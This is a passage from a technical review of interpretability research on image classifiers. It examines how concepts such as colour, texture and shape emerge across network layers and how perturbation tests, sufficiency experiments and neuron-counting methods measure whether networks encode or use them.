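$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where *m* is the class score relative to the average over all classes and *u*′ is the median activation of *u*. Unlike a connection weight in the Visual Concept Connectome, this takes the size of the effect into account. The researchers then removed the selected features in one layer and measured how much the selected features in later layers weakened. In a standard vision transformer, their measure of this drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. The links therefore capture some real influence on later features,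 but not all influence on a late feature has to run through the selected ones.

### Colours first, objects later

Researchers can study which properties appear in which layers without tracing the connections between them. Convolutional networks have an obvious reason to start with simple properties, since their early units cover only a small part of the image. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined whether vision transformers, which don't have this limit, still develop concepts in the same order.

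They studied four transformers with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from labelled images, and CLIP from images with captions. DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. Each has 12 layers, and the researchers labelled 768 neurons per layer using *CLIP-Dissect*, a method that compares the images that activate a neuron most with a list of words. They used about 113,000 images and 20,000 common English words. The score of a word *c* for a neuron is

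$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(c \mid B)] - \lambda \log p(c),$$

where *B* is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for words that fit many images anyway. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which left a little over 40% of the neurons. They then sorted the labels into categories, including 45 colour words, 74 words for textures and materials, and 449 for objects and machines.

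Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. In the model trained on labelled images, 19 first-layer neurons got the label "green". Textures and materials appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant in late layers. ResNet-50 followed the same order, with more textures in the middle. In *VisualScratchpad* (2026), sparse features from a larger CLIP model likewise progressed from colours and simple textures to objects and then to whole scenes.

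Late layers may still respond to colour even though the colour labels disappear. As in Network Dissection, each neuron gets only one label, which can hide a response to colour. A transformer also adds each layer's output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which can carry colour information from the first layer to the last. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further on bird photographs, the share of colour labels rose. The categories don't include shape, so the study can't show where outlines appear.

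### Exceptions to the order

Almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers had texture or material labels, more than in the other models. DINOv2's middle layers activated most strongly on visually complex images, while in the other models the complexity of the most activating images rose steadily towards the last layers. InceptionV1's features don't follow a strict order from simple to complex either. Its first layer has both edge and colour-contrast detectors, but units for the absence of colour appear only in the fourth, after lines and tiny curves. The fifth layer has both simple colour units and units for small heads.

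Vision transformers also have early features that don't fit well under colour, texture or shape. The study of the residual replacement model had people annotate 6,600 features and found some that respond to particular rows or columns of the image, whatever is there. A first-layer feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner lined up with the squares into which the transformer cuts the image, and not when it was split between squares, so the feature depends on position as well as shape.

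A feature's depth can change during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked sparse features across layers and stages of training. They found that the layer in which a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a later one. But they matched features by how similarly those features ranked the same images. If most of the strongly red images in a dataset show strawberries, this method could match an early feature for red with a late feature for strawberries.

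## Changing one aspect of an image and measuring the concept's response

The connections between layers left it unclear whether the bird-head concept in the indigo bunting's graph depends on blue. Changing the blue and measuring the concept again would test this more directly. Nauta and colleagues use this idea in a procedure that alters a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and records how much a prototype's similarity score changes. This measures the prototype's sensitivity to each aspect without colour or texture labels.

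### How ProtoPNet scores a match

Let $g_{j,k}$ be ProtoPNet's similarity score, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), for prototype *j* and photograph *k*, where *d* is the squared distance in activation space from the prototype to the closest grid cell. A perfect match scores log(1/ε), which is 9.2 if ε is 0.0001, and the score approaches 0 as *d* grows. Because of the logarithm, the same change in *d* affects the score much more in a photograph that already matches the prototype well. In the sparrow example from Chen and colleagues, the scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to *d* values of about 0.02 and 0.31. If an alteration added 0.02 to both values, the first score would fall by 0.7 and the second by only 0.05.

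### Five ways to alter a photograph

Nauta and colleagues chose aspects that matter to human vision, drawing on research in data visualisation and neuroscience. They left out size, position and angle because they expected these to have little effect on the network.

| Aspect | Alteration | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shift the hue of every pixel | Brightness differences change |
| Saturation | Blend the image with its greyscale version | Edges between colours of equal brightness get fainter |
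| Contrast | Blend the image with a uniform grey of its average brightness | Colours get paler |
| Shape | Shift pixels along sine waves, horizontally and vertically | Surface patterns bend too |
| Texture | Smooth the image with a non-local means filter | Faint contours blur |

The side effects can be large. Shifting the hue by 120° turns the red foot pixel (200, 60, 40) into a green one (40, 200, 60), and the grass-green pixel (40, 140, 48) into a blue one (48, 40, 140). Both pixels convert to a grey of 100 before the shift, but to greys of 136 and 54 after it, so the foot gains a brightness edge. Smaller shifts have smaller effects of the same kind.

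Contrast and saturation overlap even more. Blending the foot pixel half and half with its own grey gives (150, 80, 70), which lowers its saturation from 0.8 to 0.53. If the photograph's average grey is 120, the contrast change gives (160, 90, 80), with a saturation of 0.5. A prototype that responds to vivid colour would therefore become less similar to the image under both changes, and would seem to depend on contrast as well.

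The non-local means filter replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. This blurs fine, irregular plumage while keeping the bird's outline. But it can leave bold, regular stripes intact, because it averages black pixels mainly with other black pixels. A prototype with a low texture score may therefore still respond to a repeating pattern.

Nauta and colleagues also left out overall brightness, reasoning that people recognise objects under very different levels of daylight. This is a gap for birds, because a brown wing and an orange one can differ only in brightness, and none of the five changes isolates that difference.

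### From one photograph to a score for the prototype

The *local importance* of aspect *i* is the difference between the prototype's similarity to the original photograph and its similarity to the altered one, $\hat g$:

$$\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}.$$

Both scores refer to the same grid cell, so a match elsewhere in the altered photograph can't make up for one lost in that cell. The value is positive if the alteration weakened the match and negative if it strengthened the match, as might happen if a hue shift turned orange feet red.

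The *global importance* describes the prototype in general. It is an average over all the training photographs, weighted by their original similarity to the prototype:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}^{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k}\, g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}.$$

For example, one photograph might show a duck with visible red feet, and another a duck on the water with its feet hidden. The first has a similarity of 4 to the foot prototype, which drops to 2.8 after a hue shift, so its local importance is 1.2. The second has a similarity of 0.2 before and after, so its local importance is 0. Because the second photograph has no visible foot to recolour, this 0 does not show that hue is unimportant. A plain average counts both photographs equally and gives 0.6. Weighting each by its original similarity gives (1.2 × 4 + 0 × 0.2)/(4 + 0.2) = 1.14, close to the 1.2 for the photograph with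 visible feet.

The weighting works less well when most photographs lack the prototype, because the small weights of the irrelevant photographs add up. The bird dataset has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. If 30 photographs behave like the first duck and the other 5,964 like the second, the weighted average is 144/1,313 = 0.11. This is much better than the plain average of 0.006, but still less than a tenth of the effect on a visible foot.

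This dilution affects all five aspects of one prototype equally, so one can still rank the aspects. Comparing different prototypes is riskier, because a part that many birds share will get higher scores than a rare part that is just as sensitive to hue. Averaging over only the best-matching photographs, such as the top 50, would reduce the problem.

### Making the changes equally strong

A ranking of aspects also depends on how strongly one alters each aspect. If the contrast change turned every photograph black, contrast would always rank as important. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the five changes until each moved the network's activations by about the same average distance, 0.0002.

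This rules out the crudest distortions, but it also limits the conclusions. If a network hardly responds to hue, it takes a large hue shift to move its activations by 0.0002, while a slight warp may be enough for shape. The adjustment therefore makes hue and shape look about equally influential overall. The scores can still show that one prototype depends more on hue than other prototypes do, but not that the network as a whole relies more on hue than on shape.

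In an earlier version of the paper, Nauta and colleagues instead inferred that the changes were similar in strength from the median global score, which was close to zero for all five aspects. They also concluded from this that ProtoPNet uses the five aspects similarly. However, a change too weak to affect anything would also produce a median of zero.

Changes of equal average strength can also affect individual photographs very differently. A grey pixel has no hue to shift, so the hue change barely affects a grey bird. If a dataset contains many dull birds, the shift has to be larger to reach the target average, and the colourful birds then change by more than the average. Part of the difference between a cardinal prototype and a sparrow prototype may come from this uneven change rather than from what the prototypes have learned.

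Unnatural changes cause a separate problem. Training images of real birds include few purple ducks and probably none with wavy outlines, so the network's activations for such a picture may move away from every prototype at once. Each prototype would then seem to depend on hue or shape. As a control, one could add meaningless noise that moves the activations by the same distance, and count only the drop in similarity that exceeds the drop caused by the noise.

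### Red feet, eye stripes and green spots

Nauta and colleagues applied the procedure to all 2,000 prototypes of their ProtoPNet, which classified 78.3% of new bird photographs correctly by species. The network in the earlier version of the paper reached 77.4%, and Chen and colleagues reported 80.2% for their network.

Many of the scores fit what a person would guess. For one prototype showing a white pelican, hue and the shape of the beak explained the match with a new photograph. Other scores were more surprising, including the foot prototype's high score for hue and low score for shape. For another prototype, which shows a red eye, the match depended on the stripes at the eye rather than on the colour red, as a person might expect. The scores only rank hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture, so a person has to look at the patch and decide which visible feature, such as stripes, fits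 the ranking.

In the earlier version, a greenish patch from a spotted catbird scored high for texture, contrast and saturation but not for hue. Since the contrast change also makes colours paler, it is hard to tell whether contrast and saturation both matter to this prototype.

That version also compares the spread of the global scores, which varied widely between prototypes for hue and shape but usually stayed moderate for contrast, saturation and texture. Nauta and colleagues point out that hue and shape also convey information to people more effectively than contrast or saturation. But the spread may partly reflect the photographs, because a hue shift changes a vivid bird a lot and a grey one almost not at all.

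A high hue score doesn't show which hue the prototype responds to most strongly. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that a statement such as "color is important" leaves open which colour matters. They built a prototype network with two branches. One receives the photograph in greyscale, and the other processes a tiny colour copy one pixel at a time, so it has no information about shape or texture. The network multiplies the two branches' similarity scores, so a bird's head that scores 0.9 for shape and texture but only 0.2 for colour gets a combined score of 0.18.

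Each explanation shows users grey patches next to a bar of the matching colours. In a study by Pach and colleagues, participants identified the correct answer more often with these explanations than with those of an earlier prototype network. The design separates colour from shape and texture, but does not separate shape from texture. For an existing prototype, one could instead shift the image's hue in small steps around the colour circle and note where the similarity peaks. This would identify the colour that produces the strongest response, without retraining the network.

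### What the checks on the prototypes can show

Nobody knows the true importance of hue for a learned prototype, so Nauta and colleagues couldn't check their scores against correct answers and mostly inspected examples instead. For the greenish catbird patch, they found the test photographs of other species that matched it best. These showed dotted patterns with strong contrast, and not all of them were green, which supports the low score for hue.

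This check is sensible because it uses unaltered photographs, which avoids unnatural changes. But the researchers already knew the explanation when they judged the pictures, and they describe only some of the prototypes. A stronger test would ask people who haven't seen the scores to say what the best-matching photographs have in common, much as Zhou and colleagues did for neurons.

The earlier version of the paper also tests whether similar prototypes have similar explanations. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, 194 were close together in activation space without being identical. Nauta and colleagues treated each prototype's five global scores as a point in space and found an average distance of 0.013 between the explanations of these close pairs, compared with 0.119 for all pairs. They describe the explanations as consistent and robust, but the scores have to agree,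 because two prototypes with nearly identical activations will have nearly the same similarity to any photograph, altered or not. The result is more useful as a sign of redundancy in the network, where another 82 prototypes were exact duplicates.

The statistical argument has a more basic flaw, which is that Nauta and colleagues take very small p-values as evidence of no difference. They use Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups. Its p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal, so a very small value is evidence that the means differ.

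A large p-value also wouldn't have shown that the scores from training photographs carry over to new ones. With 2,000 scores in each group, means of 0.10 and 0.11, and a standard deviation of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.002, although the difference hardly matters. With five scores in each group, means of 0.10 and 0.20, and the same standard deviation, it is about 0.15, although one mean is twice the other. To show that two sets of scores agree, one has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then test whether the true difference is smaller. Correlating each prototype's score on training photographs with its score on new ones would also help, since the two means can be equal even if every prototype's score changes.

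Because of the flaw, this test provides no evidence that the scores generalise, though they still might. The evidence for the red foot and the eye stripes is the measured change in similarity and people's judgement of the pictures.

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the five aspects as separate, although smoothing can slightly affect shape. Changing one aspect at a time can also miss combinations, for example when either redness or webbing is enough for a prototype.

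### Using the procedure on concept vectors and sparse features

The procedure only needs a number that rises when the concept is present. For a concept vector *v*, this can be the product of the vector and the activations. If *a* stands for the activations of the original photograph and $\hat a$ for those of the altered one, the local importance is

$$\phi_{\text{local}} = v\cdot a - v\cdot\hat a = v\cdot(a-\hat a).$$

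The change in concept score is the part of the movement in activation space that lies along the concept vector. If a hue shift moves the activations from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the score falls from 2.0 to 1.4. This calculation uses a real change in the image, whereas TCAV's derivative describes the effect of a small hypothetical step along the vector.

The test could also expose impure vectors. In the dataset where only triangles were red, the vector for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle". Turning a red triangle into a red square should then lower the score for "red", even though the colour stays the same. However, the training data contained no red squares, so the network's response would also involve some extrapolation.

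The weighted average needs adjusting because concept scores, unlike ProtoPNet's similarities, can be negative. If one photograph's score of 4 falls by 1.2 and another's score of −3.5 doesn't change, the formula gives an average fall of 4.8/0.5 = 9.6, eight times the first photograph's fall. Averaging only over photographs that score above some threshold avoids this.

Sparse features suit the weighting better because most of them are exactly zero in most images. Photographs without the feature therefore get no weight and don't dilute the average. But the average also ignores photographs in which an alteration switches the feature on. For example, turning red feet green would activate a feature for green feet, but the original photographs have a weight of zero.

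Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features active, so changing an image can switch a feature off by strengthening other features, even if the evidence for the feature itself didn't change. The feature's activation before this selection would show whether that has happened.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, name sparse features by changing one aspect of an image at a time. They first select the few features that a task needs, such as 34 out of 8,192 for a dataset with ten classes. An *agent*, a program in which a vision-language model writes and runs its own experiments, then investigates each one. They instruct the agent to treat a label such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis and find out whether shape, texture, colour, a single part or the background drives the activation, for example by recolouring a picture or changing the surface within the same silhouette.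 The agent must also explicitly rule out any attribute that the feature doesn't need.

The agent's instructions resemble Nauta and colleagues' procedure, but the agent works with far less evidence. It can run up to 25 rounds of experiments, but under its instructions it should use very few pictures and may skip the experiments if the example images seem decisive. Nauta and colleagues altered each of the 5,994 training photographs in five ways, producing almost 30,000 images. A handful of edits can show that a feature still responded after one recolouring, but not how much hue matters on average.

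One name was also too specific. The agent called a feature a petrol-pump nozzle or a car's fuel inlet, but the feature also fired on handles that more plausibly belonged to chainsaws. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen features.

### Rendered scenes and generated edits

Filters alter the whole photograph, so a hue shift changes the background along with the object. Computer graphics offers more control. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a tool that renders a three-dimensional object and shows a network's activations while the user moves sliders for texture, lighting, background, hue or saturation. Another slider gradually turns a dog's shape into a cat's while the surface stays the same.

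When Sietzen and colleagues removed a dog's texture in this way, dog-related neurons in InceptionV1 became less active and the network classified the image as a piggy bank. A version trained to resist deliberately misleading images classified it as a Siberian husky. The silhouette stayed exactly the same, which no smoothing filter can guarantee. But in computer graphics, a "texture" is an image wrapped around the object, and that image also contains the object's colours. Removing it left a pale, smooth dog, so some of the neurons may have become less active because the fur's colour was gone rather than its grain.

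Rendering needs a three-dimensional model of every object, whereas a generative image editor can alter an ordinary photograph according to written instructions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) includes one instruction to make the subject clearly red and another to make it clearly blue. Both require the editor to preserve everything else, including the subject's shape and material, the background and the lighting.

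To test a concept, one could compare the red and blue versions with each other instead of with the original. Both have gone through the editor, so artefacts common to all edited pictures should largely cancel out. An artefact that occurs only in the blue version would still distort the result.

Image-editing models don't always make the requested change. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used generative models to change the texture, shape, parts, background or style of 90 objects in up to 20 steps. When they checked 100 of the resulting pictures by hand, 18% were faulty or otherwise undesirable. Klotz and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10% for their edited pairs. Faulty pictures can create an effect on their own. If 18% of the edits damage the object and lower a concept's score by 2, while the correct edits change nothing, the average drop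 is 0.36. A researcher who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that the aspect affects the score.

Tür and colleagues tested vision-language models and people, and both accepted changes to texture more readily than changes to shape. They didn't examine concepts inside the models, but their graded edits would be useful for doing so. A series of recolourings, unlike a single one, shows whether a concept's score falls gradually or drops sharply at a particular shade. For texture, Tür and colleagues made one edited picture and blended it with the original in steps, so every step contains the same edit. For shape, they repeatedly edited the previous result, so errors can build up.

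Generative edits can also remove a whole object. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to check its names for neurons in a scene classifier. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation to almost zero. This is good evidence that each neuron depends on something about its object, but the edit removes the object's colour, texture and shape together, so it can't show which of them the neuron responds to.

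Some edits left the object in place or added artefacts, so Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that when a test fails, it can be unclear whether the concept's name or the edit is wrong. Testing the edited picture with other concepts would help to show which. If recolouring a steam train also lowers the activation of neurons for wheels and tracks, the editor has probably changed more than the colour.

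### Tests with known answers

Checking whether such experiments lead to correct conclusions requires models whose sensitivities are known in advance. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 such models, covering 18 types of dependence, including colour and material. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. It returns its full score when the object is present with the right attribute, and lowers the score by an adjustable amount when the attribute is missing.

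Their agent, SAIA, generates and edits pictures to find the attribute. For example, it might change the colour of a suit to see whether the suit detector's score drops. After reaching a conclusion, it generates one set of pictures that should score high and another that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, it starts again with a new hypothesis, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, and the conclusions generally got more accurate with each one. Nauta and colleagues' procedure records the effects of the original changes but doesn't test the explanation on new pictures.

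The 130 models are easier to investigate than a typical prototype, since each has one deliberate dependence, which a separate component controls. Their scores also describe whole models rather than concepts inside a network. For prototypes, one could train one ProtoPNet on artificial birds whose species differ only in the colour of their feet, and another on birds whose species differ only in the webbing. Hue should then have the highest importance score in the first network, and shape in the second.

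## Information about an aspect that is present but may go unused

If two artificial bird species differ only in the colour of their feet, a network can learn to tell them apart in only one way. Real photographs usually offer several ways, so a statement such as "foot colour matters for this species" could mean any of three things:

- Sufficiency: the colour of the feet would be enough to recognise the species.
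- Encoding: the network's activations contain the colour of the feet.
- Use: the network's answer depends on that colour.

Whether an aspect is sufficient depends on the photographs and on how well the learner can extract it from them, not on any particular trained network. A trained network may never learn a colour that would be sufficient.

### Classifying from one aspect at a time

Ge and colleagues measured sufficiency with the three images they made from each photograph: depth within the object's outline, four grey patches, and phase-scrambled colours. They trained a separate ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on each kind of image, then compared the networks on three sets of ImageNet classes, chosen because they expected shape, texture or colour to matter most.

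| Classes chosen for | Original object | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 97% | 90% | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 96% | 64% | 81% | 65% | 91% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 95% | 70% | 73% | 82% | 92% |

The expected aspect gave the best single result each time, but the others did well too. On the classes chosen for shape, the colour network reached 71% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing among 12 classes. If all three networks classified the same test images, at least 74% of those images could be classified correctly from shape alone and also from texture alone (90 + 84 − 100). An ordinary network trained on these photographs could therefore rely on either, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy.

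Ge and colleagues also asked 109 people to classify the same kinds of images, with two ordinary photographs of each class for reference.

| Classes chosen for | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90.0% | 49.0% | 16.8% |
| Texture | 33.1% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| Colour | 32.3% | 19.7% | 46.5% |

People also did best with the expected aspect, and Ge and colleagues describe people's performance as similar to the networks'. The ranking is similar, but the accuracy is very different. From colour alone, people recognised 17% of the objects in the shape set, compared with the network's 71%, so information that is enough for a network may not be enough for a person. The networks had trained on hundreds of scrambled images per class, while the participants had probably never practised on any.

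### Contribution as gradient times feature

To find out how much each aspect contributes to a joint decision, Ge and colleagues keep the three trained networks fixed and remove their final classification layers. They join the remaining outputs and train a small classifier with one hidden layer on top. Let $V_s$ be the list of shape features for an image and $p^k$ the predicted probability of class $k$. The contribution of shape is

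$$S_s^k = \max\left(0,\ \sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s}\,V_s\right),$$

where the sum runs over all the shape features. Texture and colour have formulas of the same form. Averages over the images of a class describe that class, and averages over all classes describe the dataset.

Suppose each aspect has two features. The shape features are (2, 1) with gradients of (0.1, 0.2), so shape contributes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The texture features are (3, 1) with gradients of (0.1, −0.1), which gives 0.2. The colour features are (1, 2) with the same gradients as texture, which gives −0.1, and the formula sets this to 0. The shares are then 67% for shape, 33% for texture and 0% for colour, although the colour features affected the prediction by counting against the class.

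In the appendix to *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge and colleagues add a more direct measure, the accuracy the classifier loses without one aspect. Each cell below gives the contribution share, followed by this loss in percentage points.

| Classes chosen for | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47%, 9 points | 34%, 3 points | 19%, 1 point |
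| Texture | 5%, 7 points | 65%, 10 points | 30%, 1 point |
| Colour | 11%, 5 points | 19%, 4 points | 70%, 9 points |

Ge and colleagues call the two measures consistent, and both rank the same aspect first in each set, but they differ on the rest. In the texture set, colour's share is six times that of shape, but leaving out shape reduces accuracy seven times as much as leaving out colour.

Redundancy can explain why an aspect gets a large share of the credit even though removing it causes only a small loss. If colour and texture each provide enough evidence for the right class, both get credit, but the classifier can still choose that class without one of them. The opposite can happen when the absence of a feature is informative. The lack of a long neck shows that a bird isn't a heron, but if the long-neck feature is zero, its product with any gradient is also zero, so it gets no credit.

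### Bird colours and green army trucks

On photographs of 200 bird species, colour had a share of 58%, and shape and texture had 21% each. Ge and colleagues find this plausible, since birds have similar bodies and are all covered in feathers. The shares varied widely between species, with colour at 99.2% for the Kentucky warbler, texture at 72.7% for the American pipit and shape at 44.8% for Bewick's wren.

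Part of the 58% may really be due to texture, because phase scrambling preserves much of a surface's contrast and correlation. The depth map may also lose small forms such as the web of a foot, which would make shape look less useful than it is. Ge and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their images. The joins between the four patches add lines that aren't on the object, and four patches can't cover the glass, metal, rubber and paint of a car. The program that finds the object sometimes selects the water instead of the boat.

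On a collection of vehicle pictures, the overall shares were 35% for shape, 32% for texture and 33% for colour, which Ge and colleagues consider too even to support a conclusion. The shares were less even within individual classes. Shape had the largest share for boats (40%) and cars (44%), while colour had the largest share for pickup trucks (53%) and military vehicles (52%). The military vehicles in this collection are always the same green, and colour would be much less useful if the collection included desert camouflage.

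The shares also depend on the small classifier that combines the features. When Ge and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one and kept the same shape, texture and colour networks, colour's share in the colour set rose from 70% to 95%. The order of the aspects stayed the same in all three sets, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

These numbers may not hold for a different network, even one trained on the same photographs. Ge and colleagues forced their model to process shape, texture and colour separately, but an ordinary network can combine them from the first layer or ignore one of them. The 58% for birds is therefore not enough to conclude that hue will matter most to a ProtoPNet's prototypes, let alone to the one for the red foot.

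Whether a single aspect is sufficient also depends on how one tests it. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) trained networks to assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel of a street scene. A network trained only on contour maps had an average IoU over the classes of 13.4% on ordinary photographs. When the researchers also converted the test photographs to contour maps, it scored 55.8%, compared with 65.2% for a network trained and tested on unaltered photographs. The contours contained most of the information needed, but the network trained on them couldn't extract them from a photograph.

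Mütze and colleagues also trained networks on texture and colour without the objects' shapes. These networks scored 20.1% on the real street scenes and 56.5% on scenes from a driving simulator. Mütze and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the simulator's small set of textures, which makes each texture a good clue to the object. Unlike Ge and colleagues, they isolated colour by having a network process only one pixel at a time, so it could not use texture. This network scored 11.3% on the real scenes.

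### Counting neurons for shape and texture

To study encoding, one has to look inside a trained network. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimate how many of a layer's neurons encode each aspect. They use style transfer to repaint photographs in five textures, and then form two kinds of pairs:

- Shape pairs show the same photograph in two different textures.
- Texture pairs show photographs of two different kinds of object in the same texture.

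If a neuron encodes shape, its activations for the two pictures of a shape pair should be similar. Let $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ be the activations of neuron $i$ for the first and second picture. Their correlation across all pairs is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}.$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, this also sets a minimum for the *mutual information*, the amount that one activation reveals about the other:

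$$\mathrm{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \ge -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

Suppose a neuron's activations for four shape pairs are (4, 3), (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their correlation is 0.8, so the mutual information is at least 0.51 with natural logarithms. For four texture pairs, the same neuron's activations are (4, 1), (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and their correlation is 0. The neuron encodes something that stays the same when the texture changes, but nothing that the texture determines.

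Islam and colleagues add up the correlations of all neurons to get one score for shape and one for texture, and set a fixed baseline score for everything else. A softmax function then divides the layer's neurons among shape, texture and a remainder, in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. The scores must be rescaled first, because raw sums in the hundreds would assign nearly every neuron to the category with the largest score. The results are for the last stage of each network, which has 2,048 neurons.

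| Network | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-101 | 365 | 667 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel receptive field | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel receptive field | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel receptive field | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 trained on both, then on ordinary ones | 376 | 640 |

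BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only process small patches, so they can't represent a long outline. As expected, they have fewer shape neurons and more texture neurons. Deeper ResNets have slightly more shape neurons. Training on pictures with random textures, where only the objects' forms predict the label, has a much larger effect. This mainly changes the last two of the network's five stages, while the first stage has 12.5% shape neurons regardless of training.

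These figures don't count particular neurons. A layer in which every neuron encodes a little shape can get the same number as one in which a few neurons encode a lot. The softmax also never gives an aspect zero neurons. The BagNet with a 9-pixel field still gets 276 shape neurons, and it's unclear how many of these reflect short pieces of outline and how many the formula would assign to any aspect. Islam and colleagues note that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline and scaling, so comparisons between networks are more meaningful.

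The shares always add up to 100%, so an increase in shape neurons lowers the number of texture neurons even if texture correlations stay the same. One can check for this by comparing texture with the remainder, whose score is fixed. The texture count is 0.69 times the remainder in the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.46 times in the network trained on repainted pictures, so the texture correlations did fall.

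The labels "shape" and "texture" are imprecise. Islam and colleagues define shape as the object's silhouette, but two versions of the same photograph also share the background, the layout and the object's class. A neuron that responds to birds of any outline could therefore count as a shape neuron. Style transfer usually transfers colours along with the surface pattern, so some texture neurons may encode colour.

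### Encoded shape and the network's answers

Islam and colleagues compared each network's share of shape neurons with its preference for shape. They tested the networks on pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes. They measured preference as the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Network | Training pictures | Shape neurons | Preference for shape |
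|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 17% | 22% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 18% | 43% |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 17% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | Repainted | 26% | 81% |
| AlexNet | Repainted | 26% | 76% |
| VGG-16 | Repainted | 27% | 77% |

In all three networks, training on repainted pictures raised both the share of shape neurons and how often the network chose the shape. But with ordinary training, AlexNet chose the shape about twice as often as ResNet-50, although the two had almost the same share of shape neurons. Estimating how much shape a network encodes therefore can't replace measuring how often it chooses the shape.

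The gap is even wider in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which used similar pictures with conflicting shapes and textures from 16 classes. Linear probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the pictures and the texture in 65.6%. Probes on ResNet-50's last stage identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. But AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape in only 17.5% of the pictures, and ResNet-50's in only 13.5%.

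The probes had an advantage because they were trained on such pictures and the networks weren't, but the shape information was clearly present. Less of it could be decoded from AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50's last averaging step, which suggests that these networks discard shape information just before they classify.

Islam and colleagues also tested how much of an object's silhouette a network encodes. They froze the network and trained a small read-out module on its last layer to mark the object's pixels. The module reached an IoU of 79.8% with an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 82.2% when they trained the whole network for the task and 58.0% when the network's weights were random. A network that usually relies on texture thus contains nearly all the information needed to trace the object.

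The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures had more shape neurons than the ordinary network but did slightly worse on ordinary photographs, scoring 76.4%. On repainted photographs it did better, with 60.3% against 45.7%. But when a module also had to classify each pixel, it scored only 26.4%. In one example, the network correctly classified a repainted picture as a bird, although the module could recover only part of the bird's silhouette. A correct answer on such a picture therefore does not prove that the network used the whole outline.

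### Removing shape neurons

To test more directly whether networks use this information, Islam and colleagues ranked the neurons by mutual information and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Without the top 300 shape neurons, the score for naming each pixel's class fell from 53.7% to 25.8% in the network trained on repainted pictures, and from 50.9% to 38.0% in the ordinary one. They conclude that the first network relies more on its shape neurons.

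This evidence is weak. Removing 300 neurons from the remainder also hurt the network trained on repainted pictures about twice as much as the ordinary one (23.6 points against 10.9). The repainted-picture network was worse at tracing silhouettes without its top 300 texture neurons (55.0%) than without its top 300 shape neurons (58.6%). The starting scores also suggest that the ordinary network's read-out module had one layer and the other network's had three.

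A more basic limit is that the experiment only shows which neurons the read-out module uses to segment a picture, and the module isn't part of the classifier. To learn about the classifier, one would have to switch off the same neurons or suppress shape in the photographs, then count the classifier's errors.

One probe can use information that another leaves mostly unused. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural images to distinguish object regions from background. On images where only convexity, symmetry or parallel contours marked the object, these probes did much worse than new ones trained on such images. The activations contained the shape cues, but the original probes made little use of them.

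### Colour information from grey photographs

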